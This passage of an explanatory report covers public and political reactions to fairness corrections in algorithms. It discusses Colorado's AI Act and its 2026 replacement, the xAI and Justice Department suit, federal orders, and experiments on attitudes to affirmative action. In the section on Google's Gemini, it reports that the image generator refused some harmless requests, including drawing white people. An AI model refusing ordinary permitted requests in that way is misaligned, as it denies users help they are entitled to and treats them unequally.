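Without guidance, the students split almost evenly between three standards. With guidance, 31 students chose equality of opportunity, which calls for equal shares of the people whom coaching would help. Kandul and colleagues could not distinguish the guided students' choices from random ones. Half of the possible combinations of answers led to equality of opportunity, so random answers would have produced about 27 or 28 such choices.

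Students who had chosen accuracy as their standard, which showed the smallest gap between the groups, later rated the same allocation as fairer (4.2 on average) than did students who had chosen equal shares of all job seekers (3.0). Two people who feel the same about race can therefore disagree about whether an algorithm needs correcting because they compare different percentages.

Earlier studies have also found different preferences among these standards. In one cited by Kandul and colleagues, people's choices about criminal risk and cancer risk mostly matched equal selection rates. In another they cite, on bail, a slim majority preferred equal rates of one type of error to equal accuracy. In a study of job applications, people thought an algorithm was fairer if it invited the same share of *qualified* candidates from each group than if it invited the same share of all candidates from each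 group. In the interview example, they would presumably prefer the first standard's 85 and 15 to the second's 80 and 20.

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) found in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* that people tended to prefer a loan rule that reflects how likely each applicant is to repay. Their results also gave some support to the principle of affirmative action. People seem to want decisions to depend on qualifications or repayment, but some will also make an allowance for race.

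*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) provides some indirect evidence on whether people accept corrections to biased algorithms. Participants saw more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, including the influence of irrelevant attributes such as race, and were more willing to correct decisions they believed came from an algorithm. People may therefore accept a correction to software more easily than the suggestion that they are biased themselves. But the finding does not show that people would accept separate thresholds for different groups, because removing the influence of race from a decision is closer to a group-independent algorithm than to an affirmative one.

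The source of a bias may matter too. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied how racial minorities, women and older people respond to companies whose algorithms discriminate against them. These groups reacted more negatively if the cause was unrepresentative data or a stand-in for group membership, such as a postcode. Designers can sometimes repair these faults without giving any group a preference. But the study can't show whether people who had benefited from the fault would accept its repair, because it focused on those the algorithm harmed.

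### Polls on algorithms and bias

No recent national poll appears to have broken down support for rules against AI bias by both race and party. The closest figures by race come from a 2018 Pew survey of 4,594 American adults, which Sarial-Abi and Giannetti cite. Among Black respondents, 45% thought algorithms that make financial judgements about people were unfair, compared with 25% of white respondents. For algorithms in criminal justice, the figures were 61% and 49%.

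These answers are eight years old and concern algorithms, not laws to regulate them. People may call an algorithm unfair because it disadvantages Black people, because it disadvantages white people, or because they think no machine should make such decisions. People with these different objections would probably disagree about a law like Colorado's, which aimed to prevent discrimination by algorithms. To measure support for such laws, pollsters would need to tell respondents what a law requires and whether a company could comply by treating applicants differently by race.

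## Have charges of reverse discrimination slowed fairness measures for AI?

Charges of reverse discrimination have helped slow fairness measures for AI in the United States. The effect is clearest at the federal level, where the Trump administration has used the charge to justify abandoning one of the main legal tools against biased software. It is harder to show that the charge determined what happened to Colorado's law, the first broad state law against bias in AI. The governor and business groups had sought changes for almost two years, mostly for other reasons, before anyone made the charge in court.

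For public perceptions to slow a measure, people must first see it as unfair to an advantaged group. Voters, officials, litigants or companies must then act on that view, and somebody must delay or drop a measure that would otherwise have gone ahead. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, a president who calls a law discriminatory may be responding to voters, but he may also be giving his own opinion or looking for a persuasive argument against a law he dislikes for other reasons.

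### Job tests scored within racial groups

The US Employment Service, a federal agency that helps state offices match jobseekers with employers, faced a similar dispute long before employers used AI. White applicants scored higher on average than Black and Hispanic applicants on its General Aptitude Test Battery, so an office that referred people by raw score would have referred few minority applicants. From 1981 the service encouraged offices to convert each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). A Black applicant who outscored 80% of Black test-takers received an 80. A white applicant had to outscore 80% of the "everyone else" group to receive an 80, which usually took a higher raw score.

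In 1986 the Justice Department objected that this scoring illegally discriminated against white applicants. A National Academy of Sciences committee studied the test and reported in 1989 that it predicted job performance only modestly. If two groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, and scores correlate with later performance at 0.3, the test predicts a performance gap of only 0.3 standard deviations. Ranking by raw score then rejects a larger share of capable workers from the lower-scoring group than from the higher-scoring group. The committee therefore favoured continuing to adjust the scores.

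Critics of scoring within groups also had a reasonable argument. If the test predicts equally well for everyone, a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same raw score should do equally well on average. Scoring within groups then sometimes means that the applicant with better prospects is passed over because of race.

Congress sided with the critics in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which still prohibits adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban would probably cover the separate pass marks of 71 and 66 in the interview example if a court treated the algorithm's score as a test result. American employers therefore have little legal room to equalise an algorithm's results in the most direct way.

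This episode fits the causal chain fairly well. The main objection to the scoring was that it was reverse discrimination, and Congress banned it even though an expert committee had recommended keeping it. Politicians clearly thought the complaint would move voters. In 1990 Senator Jesse Helms ran an advertisement in which a white man's hands crumpled a rejection letter while the narrator blamed a racial quota. But few voters can have known how the Employment Service scored its tests, and the advertisement doesn't show that they demanded the ban.

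The same Act wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, which gave employers stronger legal reasons to avoid unjustified gaps. The charge of reverse discrimination therefore led Congress to remove one way of closing gaps, but not to abandon the goal.

### Google's image generator

Image generators learn from pictures and captions, mostly from the internet, and tend to reproduce the patterns in them. If most pictures of chief executives show white men, a request for a chief executive will usually produce a white man. Developers have tried to correct this by steering the software towards a wider range of people when the user doesn't specify race or sex.

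Google tried to make the people in AI-generated images more diverse in Gemini, its chatbot, which began generating images of people in February 2024. The correction also affected requests for which it made no sense. According to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed against Colorado, users who asked for popes, Vikings, America's Founding Fathers or German soldiers of the 1940s got people of various races and sexes. Some users also reported that Gemini refused to draw white people but would draw people of other races. Musk and many conservative commentators accused Google of erasing white people.

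Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launch. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the software to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August with a newer model.

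The public complaint almost certainly caused the pause, but it combined two objections. One was that the pictures were historically false. A picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform offended many people who weren't concerned about how white people were treated. The other was that Gemini treated white people worse. That was accurate where it refused to draw a white couple but drew a Black one, in the ordinary sense of treating people differently by race, though nobody lost a job or a loan. Google would probably have had to fix the historical errors even if nobody had mentioned discrimination.

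Google also paused the whole feature, not just the correction, and Raghavan defended the aim of showing a range of people when a request doesn't specify race. It is hard to tell whether Google and its competitors have since become more reluctant to correct for bias, because companies publish little about how they tune their models. The incident had a more visible effect on politics, where it became a standard example of AI that sacrifices accuracy for diversity.

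### Federal orders against disparate impact and "woke AI"

In *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, the Supreme Court left open whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would have to decide the question sooner or later. He reasoned that a law penalising employers for racial gaps pushes them to consider race. The belief that Norton and Sommers described two years later makes this argument more appealing, since someone who thinks anti-white bias is the bigger problem has little reason to accept a law that mainly protects minorities at some risk to white applicants.

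President Trump adopted the argument in an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. He told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and asked the attorney general to examine whether state laws that impose it were invalid. By the end of September, the EEOC had moved to close workers' complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, and the commission's vote to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures, continued this policy.

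The order may matter more for AI than any order specifically about AI. Disparate impact is often the only discrimination claim that fits a hiring algorithm, because the algorithm can produce a gap between groups that nobody intended. Rejected applicants can still sue, but each sees only their own rejection. Finding the gap usually takes the records of thousands of applicants, which a federal agency can demand.

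In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cites the pictures Google's Gemini made of a non-white pope, Founding Fathers and Vikings as a reason, without naming Google. The Gemini incident is therefore the best-documented case of a public complaint about the treatment of white people influencing AI policy. The order covers only language models that the government buys, so it does not stop a bank from correcting a biased credit score.

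Trump then issued an order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. As xAI notes, he named only Colorado's law in the order and warned that a ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The charge that fairness corrections falsify results is true of only some corrections. An employer who changes an accurate prediction of job performance to equalise selection rates makes it less accurate. But correcting the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would bring its results closer to the truth.

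### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that make, or substantially contribute to, important decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, and legal or government services. It would have required companies that develop these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. They would also have had to give customers documents on how they had tested for it, publish a summary, and tell the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably discriminated.

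Colorado's AI Act also placed duties on the employers, banks and others that use the systems. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers at Jenner & Block, lists a risk-management programme, impact assessments and notices to the people affected. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

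The law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* different treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The definition applied to every race and both sexes, so it would also have protected a white applicant whom an algorithm rejected because of race. Because the treatment or impact had to be unlawful, a gap between groups would not alone have broken the law.

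However, systems were exempt if their sole purpose was to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In the interview example, the exemption would have covered software that chose where to advertise so that more members of B applied. It would not obviously have covered a lower pass mark for B, which changes who gets an interview but not who is in the pool. The wording is less clear for lending. A bank expands its pool of customers by approving more loans, so it might have claimed the exemption for an algorithm that approved loans more readily for one group.

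### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Its main argument was about free speech. Developers make editorial choices when they select training data, reward some answers over others and write a chatbot's standing instructions, and xAI claimed that Colorado would force it to redo that work to reflect the state's views on race. It also argued that the law was too vague and regulated business outside Colorado.

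xAI made its charge of reverse discrimination in a further claim, under the equal-protection clause, objecting that Colorado banned discrimination it disliked and exempted discrimination it favoured. The complaint's opening pages quote the exemption's purpose, to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, but leave out the words about expanding a pool, which appear only much later in the complaint. This makes the exemption sound like general permission to discriminate for a good cause.

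The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and took up only the equal-protection claim. Its press release accused states like Colorado of forcing companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products (Justice Department, 2026). Cooper and colleagues divide the department's legal case into two arguments, that the law compelled discrimination and that it authorised it.

The argument about compulsion is that almost any system will produce some differences between groups, and a company can't be sure in advance which of them a court would find unlawful. In a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department predicted that companies would therefore adjust their systems until the differences disappeared, and that "demographic calibration" would become the test of compliance.

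Some companies might have done that, particularly small ones without lawyers. But others could have met a duty of reasonable care by repairing faulty inputs, such as the internship points, or by documenting why a gap was job-related. The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores would also have discouraged separate cut-offs in hiring. The department's prediction remains untested because the law never took effect.

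The argument about authorisation relies on the exemption. Colorado could exempt conduct from its own AI law but not from federal law, so an employer that used an exempt system to turn away white applicants could still have faced a Title VII claim, on the same terms as any other employer since *Ames*. The objection is more serious as a complaint that the state was not even-handed, because a company risked a penalty if its algorithm disfavoured a group for no good reason but might not have if it did so to increase diversity.

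Colorado has not answered either argument in court. Mekelburg reports in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* that Weiser's office declined to comment on the department's move. Weiser agreed to suspend the case's deadlines and hold off enforcement, so the state did not have to file a defence. But he had earlier promised to challenge Trump's December order if the administration withheld federal money over the law.

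The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, whose lawyers argued *Griggs* before the Supreme Court, has long defended disparate-impact claims, arguing that they expose barriers that nobody admits to or even notices, and that removing an unjustified barrier favours no one. The Supreme Court partly agreed in 2015, when it allowed disparate-impact claims under the federal housing law. It also warned that liability for mere statistical gaps could push defendants towards quotas, the danger that the Justice Department said Colorado had created.

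### The law that replaced it

On 14 May 2026, less than three weeks after the Justice Department joined the case, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. It repeals the 2024 provisions and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who introduced the original law, sponsored the replacement with senators from both parties.

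| Provision | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Exemption for increasing diversity | Yes | No |
| Notice that an automated system is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation, correction of data and human review after an unfavourable decision | Yes, with review where technically feasible | Yes, with review where commercially reasonable |
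| Liability under other anti-discrimination laws | Unchanged | Unchanged, with rules for dividing fault between developer and user |
| Starting date | February 2026, later June 2026; never took effect | January 2027 |

The law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, calls the new framework "decidedly narrower". The framework mostly gives rights to individuals and no longer requires companies to look for discrimination.

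In the interview example, the employer rejects 900 of its 1,000 applicants. Under the new law, each of them should receive a plain description of the algorithm's role within 30 days and can ask for more information, but nobody has to tell them that 11% of A's applicants and 6% of B's got an interview. A rejected applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected, but the right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the fault lies in the points given for internships, every fact about the applicant may be accurate, which leaves the applicant nothing to correct.

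The new law still lets applicants sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and the Colorado General Assembly made clear that using an automated system is no defence. Developers and users of a system share liability according to their fault, and a contract generally can't shift the cost of one side's own discrimination to the other. An applicant who manages to learn of the gap therefore has a clearer way to sue the software's developer.

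Colorado's attorney general has to write rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to 11 August 2026. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the office held a public hearing on 26 October. As of early December, it does not appear to have published final rules.

Companies may not face enforcement in January even if the rules are ready. A court order of 27 April gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to request an injunction blocking the law. Weiser can't act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order extends to any law that replaced the original in the 2026 session, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, so it covers the new one. The docket up to mid-November shows no request for an injunction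 and no ruling on any of xAI's claims.

The courts may never rule on the equal-protection claim. It challenged the duty to prevent disparate impact and the diversity exemption, and the new law contains neither. xAI could still argue that the required notices and explanations are compelled speech, but that claim is unrelated to reverse discrimination.

### Why Colorado retreated

The order of events suggests that the lawsuits did not cause Colorado to drop the duty to prevent discrimination.

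| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the original law "with reservations" |
| June 2024 | Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez announce that they intend to revise it |
| May 2025 | Polis, Weiser and other leading Democrats ask for a delay until 2027 |
| August 2025 | Legislators delay the law to June 2026 but can't agree on a rewrite |
| October 2025 | Polis convenes a working group |
| December 2025 | Trump's order criticises the law |
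| 17 March 2026 | The working group publishes a draft without the duty to prevent discrimination |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues |
| 24 April 2026 | The Justice Department joins the case |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs the replacement |

The working group published its draft 23 days before xAI sued. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* confirms the group's framework became the basis of the new law. Rodriguez said of the draft in March that the group was trying to keep "the important parts of the policy", as quoted by the news site Rocky Mountain Voice.

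The lawsuits may still have affected the timing. Legislators had failed to agree on a rewrite in two sessions in 2025, then passed one within weeks of the Justice Department's intervention. The prospect of defending the old law against the federal government may have persuaded some of its supporters to accept a weaker one. But legislators already had a reason to hurry, because the session ended in mid-May and the old law was due to take effect on 30 June.

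Trump's December order is harder to rule out as an influence, because it came three months before the draft and threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. But in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Polis had already asked legislators to reconsider the law. He mainly worried then that it would hamper innovation and that each state would end up with different rules.

One of Polis's objections in 2024 did resemble the later federal argument. He noted that laws against discrimination usually target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". A person can hold that view without thinking that white people or men are the victims, and Polis did not present it as a complaint on their behalf. Still, his doubts about liability without intent and the Justice Department's attack on disparate impact both led to demands to drop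 the duty.

**Compliance costs.** Business groups opposed Colorado's AI law from the start. In 2024, the US Chamber of Commerce, the technology group Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association warned that it would hold back innovation. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, attributes the rewrite of the law to such criticism.

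The Chamber continued to object after the law stopped requiring companies to prevent disparate impact. Writing on its behalf, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations, or some other relief. He complained that the state had not estimated compliance costs and that its promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. If business opposition had been mainly about reverse discrimination, it should have faded once the requirement was removed.

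Virginia's decision also suggests that cost can be reason enough to reject a fairness measure. In March 2025, its Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's, citing the burden on AI companies and small businesses. Illinois, by contrast, banned employers from using AI that has the *effect* of discriminating. The ban came into force in January 2026, after Trump had issued all three of his orders, so the federal campaign has not stopped every state from regulating results.

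xAI would have had a free-speech case against Colorado even without the charge of reverse discrimination. It had already sued California over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, which has little to do with race. But the equal-protection claim allowed the Justice Department to join the Colorado case on xAI's side. The judge let it in because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an automatic right to join an equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. Companies therefore have a tactical reason to allege reverse discrimination, even if their main concern is control over their products.

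Supporters of the original law lost on the duty of care but have kept pressing for strong rules. At the October hearing, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for tougher rules. Weiser therefore faces demands from both sides, and most of the remaining disputes are about notices, deadlines and human review.

### Officials' arguments and public opinion

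Federal officials have openly used the charge of reverse discrimination to justify their policy, and that policy has reduced enforcement. There is much less evidence that public perceptions influenced these officials. The plaintiffs in the Colorado case are a company that objects to regulation of its product and the federal government, which wants to limit disparate-impact liability and state AI laws. No white applicant who lost a job or a loan because of an algorithm is a party to the case.

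The federal attack also did not follow a rise in the belief that white people face discrimination. In PRRI's surveys, that belief was less common in 2025 than in 2012, and any rise among Republicans was slight. The change in the party holding power explains the policy shift better than a change in public opinion does.

Public perceptions may still have influenced policy through elections. Trump campaigned against diversity programmes in 2024, and voters who saw those programmes as unfair to white people or men presumably helped to elect him. But they also voted on prices, immigration and other issues, and few probably had disparate-impact law or hiring software in mind. Since pollsters have not properly measured support for rules against AI bias, officials could not have known how many voters wanted Colorado's law repealed.

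Officials may also help create the public perception they claim to be responding to. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal against state AI laws named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. The law could no longer disadvantage anyone, but officials could still use it as an example to other states. People who repeatedly hear that such laws force companies to discriminate may come to believe it, and a later poll could then make the federal policy look like a response to public opinion.

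## What makes fairness policies more acceptable to advantaged groups?

White people and men accept fairness policies more readily when the policies give less weight to group membership. Explaining or presenting a policy differently has mostly had small effects, although in one experiment white support for job quotas doubled when respondents were told that the employer had discriminated. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys about imaginary policies, so we can infer little from it about how people would behave at work or when voting.

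### How much weight group membership gets

The broadest review, *Understanding attitudes toward affirmative action programs in employment* (Harrison, Kravitz and colleagues, 2006), covers 35 years of research and combines at least 126 samples, with about 29,000 people in total. The more weight a programme gave to group membership, the less people supported it. Lowery and colleagues found the same pattern across the four hiring policies they tested. The review's results were consistent with theories based on self-interest, on fairness and on racism, so we can't tell from them which motive matters most.

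Two later experiments by Kravitz, Bludau and Klineberg (2008), in *The Impact of Anticipated Consequences, Respondent Group, and Strength of Affirmative Action*, also found that attitudes worsened steadily as programmes became stronger. The reasons for opposition may also vary with a programme's strength. In Kravitz and Klineberg's *Predicting Affirmative Action Attitudes* (2004), race and perceived self-interest were more closely related to views of strong programmes than of weak ones, while prejudice and political orientation best predicted views of moderate programmes. Perhaps most people accept the mildest programmes and reject the strongest whatever their politics, so ideology divides them mainly over moderate ones.

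However, *Meritocracy and opposition to affirmative action* points out that a stronger programme usually both departs further from choosing on merit and raises the disadvantaged group's numbers faster. People may object to either, so an employer who wants less opposition can't tell from these studies whether to give group membership less weight or shift fewer places to the disadvantaged group.

*Bridging the Past, or Breaking From It?* (Kukula, Reinwald and colleagues, 2024) compared a mild and a stronger policy in a large German city's volunteer fire service, where about 10% of members were women. The analysis covered 266 German men, who each watched a video speech by the fire chief about a new diversity project and then read about a rule the service was considering for recruitment and promotion. The mild version encouraged women and people of foreign heritage to apply, and the stronger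 version also gave them preference among well-qualified candidates.

The men expected less fair results with the preference, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, but the size of the drop depended on how the chief presented the project in his speech. The drop was 1.08 points when he presented it as a break with the service's past, but only 0.35 points, which could be due to chance, when he presented it as a continuation of what the service stood for.

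The men could also volunteer to help with the project, and about 17% did. Although the speech made the preference sound fairer, neither the preference rule nor the speech was clearly related to volunteering (correlations of 0.01 and 0.05). Kukula and colleagues report an indirect effect, because the preference made the project seem less fair and men who thought it less fair volunteered less often. But men who disliked the project for other reasons may also have called it unfair and chosen not to volunteer.

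### Help by class instead of race

White Americans are more willing to help poor people than to help Black people. In the 1990 US General Social Survey, 92% of white respondents favoured special scholarships for economically disadvantaged children with good grades, while 69% favoured them for Black children with good grades. Feldman and Huddy found such a gap in their scholarship experiment even when all the students were poor.

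Kahlenberg, who has long supported university preferences based on economic disadvantage, argues that they would win more public support than racial preferences. In Georgetown CEW's *Majority of Americans favor affirmative action in colleges*, he said he was confident that economic preferences would also produce racially diverse classes, and that he would support considering race if they didn't.

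The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling partly tests that confidence. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Rise of Economic Affirmative Action* (2026), which argues for the class-based approach, reviews admissions in 2024 and 2025 and reports that minority enrolment at most top colleges fell less than critics of the ruling had forecast. It also reports that these colleges appear to be enrolling more economically disadvantaged students. Even so, the Black share of enrolment fell at nearly all of the elite colleges that Bloomberg examined. Many poor applicants are white, which makes class an imperfect substitute for race but probably also makes class-based policies more appealing to white voters.

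Another approach is to keep a policy open to everyone and argue for it in terms of class. English and Kalla tested this in 2021 with six proposals, including a higher minimum wage and student debt relief. An argument about economic inequality raised support by 2.1 percentage points, according to their main result as quoted on the blog Jabberwocking. Arguments about racial equality, or about race and class together, had no detectable effect overall. *Race- and Class-Based Messaging and Anti-Carceral Policy Support* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025) reports that the class argument worked among both white and Black respondents, while the race argument worked only among Black respondents. The result concerns broad economic policies, and a two-point gain would rarely decide a vote.

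### Explaining where racial inequality comes from

Some researchers think advocates can mention race without losing white support if they also explain what causes racial inequality. Burns, Callaghan and colleagues (2025) tested this in two online experiments with white Americans, reported in the Northwestern University working paper *Framing Intergroup Inequality as Structural Improves White American Support for Equity-Enhancing Policy*. In both experiments, participants rated their support for economic policies, such as narrowing income gaps and guaranteeing jobs, on a scale from 1 to 7. None of the policies named in the paper is a racial preference.

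In the first experiment, 873 people read an article about class inequality, about racial inequality and the laws and institutions that maintain it, or about the racial make-up of the population. In the second, 756 people watched a video about either class or racial inequality. Some versions also described structural barriers, such as discrimination in lending.

| Average rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
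|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies: race mentioned, causes not explained | 4.11 | 4.97 |
| Support for the policies: structural causes of racial inequality | 4.38 (p = 0.049) | 5.27 (p = 0.053) |
| Perceived anti-white bias: race mentioned, causes not explained | 4.86 | 3.94 |
| Perceived anti-white bias: structural causes of racial inequality | 4.65 (p = 0.042) | 3.70 (p = 0.148) |

All four differences were in the direction the researchers expected, but two were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second experiment showed no clear effect on perceived anti-white bias. The results became clear only when Burns and colleagues pooled the experiments. In the pooled data, explaining structural causes raised support by 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.30), or about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, and lowered perceived anti-white bias by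 0.17 standard deviations.

But the two experiments made different comparisons. In the first, the article that left out structural causes did not discuss inequality at all. Its readers may have been less supportive because they had not been told that inequality was growing, rather than because they had not been told its causes. The second experiment is the better test, but it was inconclusive on its own. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe the work as exploratory.

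Messages about class that left race out worked at least as well. In the first experiment, the article about class inequality produced the highest average support (4.59), although its lead over the article about racial inequality could be due to chance. Across both experiments, support was 0.25 standard deviations higher with a class message than with a message that mentioned race but not structural causes.

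Other experiments have had mixed results on whether such explanations persuade white people. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens describe an experiment in which Christiani and colleagues (2024) told white Americans that Black Americans were as willing as white people to get a COVID-19 vaccine but had more trouble getting time off work or reaching a clinic. This information raised support for five policies, including scholarships for Black Americans. In their own experiment, Brock-Petroshius and Gilens gave 2,320 voters in Los Angeles County arguments about race, class or both for relying less on police and jails. None clearly raised support among white or Asian voters, but an argument that combined race and class raised support among Black and Latino voters.

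The topic may explain the difference. People can easily blame crime on the person who commits it, but few would blame someone for living far from a clinic. Employers may also have a harder time defending a hiring policy, because many people attribute a rejection to the applicant's own abilities.

People can also accept a new explanation of inequality without changing their minds about policy. Quinn (2024), in *Experimental Effects of "Opportunity Gap" and "Achievement Gap" Frames*, found that Americans gave slightly higher priority to closing a racial "opportunity gap" in education than to closing an "achievement gap" (0.11 standard deviations). Reading about unequal opportunities also made them a little less likely to blame culture or individuals for the gap, but their policy preferences did not detectably change. Similarly, Lima and colleagues found that reading about past discrimination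 did not improve opinions of affirmative algorithms.

### Naming the employer's own discrimination

A more specific reason had a much larger effect in an older survey described in Stanford Magazine's *Justification Experiment* (2012). Interviewers asked whether the law should require large companies to give a certain number of jobs to Black people. They gave a third of the sample no reason, told another third that Black people were underrepresented in the company's workforce, and told the rest that the company was known to discriminate against Black people.

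| Reason given | White respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Black people are underrepresented | 22% |
| The company has discriminated | 42% |

A gap alone persuaded almost no white respondents to support the quota, presumably because they could think of other explanations for the gap. When discrimination was proven, the quota became a remedy for it and support doubled, although most respondents were still opposed. The question also left no doubt that discrimination had occurred. People would have that doubt in practice, since employers rarely admit to discrimination and courts can take years to establish it.

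This may help explain why the paragraphs about past discrimination had so little effect in the experiments on algorithms. They described hiring or bail in general, so a participant could accept them and still think that this employer or court had done nothing that needed correcting. Showing that a specific algorithm underrates one group might work better, but the Stanford result is about companies and quotas, so it can't establish that.

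People's opinion of a policy also depends on the alternative they have in mind. In one experiment by Brown's team, participants liked a harmless plan more when they saw it alongside a harmful one.

### Diversity messages that include the majority

An ordinary diversity statement can make white applicants expect unfair treatment, so some researchers have tried rewording it. One approach, *all-inclusive multiculturalism*, explicitly counts the majority as part of an organisation's diversity. Jansen, Otten and Van der Zee ran two experiments in *Being part of diversity* to test whether this makes majority members feel more included and more supportive of diversity efforts. McClanahan, Birnbaum and Shih (2022) accept in *Diversity Messages That Invite Allies to Diversity Efforts* that this approach may reduce resistance, but they cite a 2021 study by Small and colleagues in which racial minorities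 felt they belonged less after an all-inclusive message than after a conventional one.

McClanahan and colleagues therefore tried a message that still focused on minorities but invited everyone to help as allies. They changed only 15 of the 296 words in a company's recruitment video. Across their studies (6,404 participants in total), the invitation made people feel more able to contribute to diversity efforts (0.26 standard deviations) and more included in them (0.20). Racial minorities liked the new message as much as the usual one.

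However, the invitation barely changed what people thought of the company, making them feel more positive about it by only 0.07 standard deviations. Someone who had seen the invitation would rate the company higher than someone who had not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the invitation had no effect. In an experiment with 858 white Americans, those who saw the invitation said they would take part more in activities such as mentoring, but they were no more willing for the company to spend money on these activities.

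Real messages can have effects that such questionnaires miss. In *Diversity statements can activate stereotype threat*, Chuan and Johnson (2024) sent 3,825 first-year college students emails with or without a diversity statement. The statement reduced interest in academic support, especially among men, and men's grades fell while women's rose. In follow-up surveys, Black and Hispanic students who had received it worried more about stereotypes. No version of the statement was addressed to the majority, so the experiment can't show whether one would have avoided these effects.

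Field experiments like this one and the German fire service study are rare. None appears to have followed a real fairness policy for several years to test whether a milder design or a better explanation keeps it in place.

### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

A designer can sometimes reduce a disparity without giving any applicant a preference. A *less discriminatory alternative* is a model that serves the employer's or lender's purpose about as well as the current one but with a smaller gap between groups. Such alternatives often exist because many ways of choosing among people can be equally accurate but produce different disparities, which computer scientists call *model multiplicity* (*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, 2024).

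Suppose the invented employer trains two models on the same records. Each picks 100 applicants, of whom 80 would do the job well. Both pick the strongest applicants but make different mistakes on the borderline ones, so the first picks 88 people from A and 12 from B, while the second picks 83 and 17. Switching to the second model lets the employer narrowly pass the four-fifths rule without losing accuracy. A loses five places, but the same model and cut-off still apply to every applicant.

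To search for such a model, the employer would train many versions with different inputs and settings, discard those that predict too poorly, and compare the gaps the rest produce. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types of model as well as adjusting a single type. The employer should then check the selected model on new applicants, because the smallest gap among hundreds of models may be partly due to chance.

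*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a better alternative exists for nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact, and that companies should have to make a reasonable effort to find it. Rejected applicants can't easily search for it because they have neither the model nor the data. The duty would still need limits, because the search has no natural end and people can disagree about how much accuracy or money a company should give up, or how much risk it should accept, to reduce the gap between groups.

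No published experiment appears to have tested whether the public accepts a less discriminatory model more readily than separate thresholds for each group. Research on employment programmes suggests that it might, because such a model doesn't use group membership to decide about any individual. A rejected applicant from group A also can't point to someone from group B who got an interview with a lower score.

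But the employer uses group membership to choose between models. People from A might object if they learned that the employer had picked the second model in order to select more people from B, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does object to that purpose. Acceptance may also depend on whether people think the original gap reflects a real difference between the groups, as it did for the cancer-detection systems that Tong and colleagues described.

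### Does acceptance come at the cost of the remedy?

The policies that advantaged groups like best may do the least for disadvantaged groups. Kukula and colleagues note that preferences in hiring and promotion presumably increase a group's representation more than outreach does, but also meet the most resistance. Similarly, Burns and colleagues argue that leaving race out of a message may win white support in the short run but keeps people ignorant of the extent of racial inequality, which makes the next policy harder to defend.

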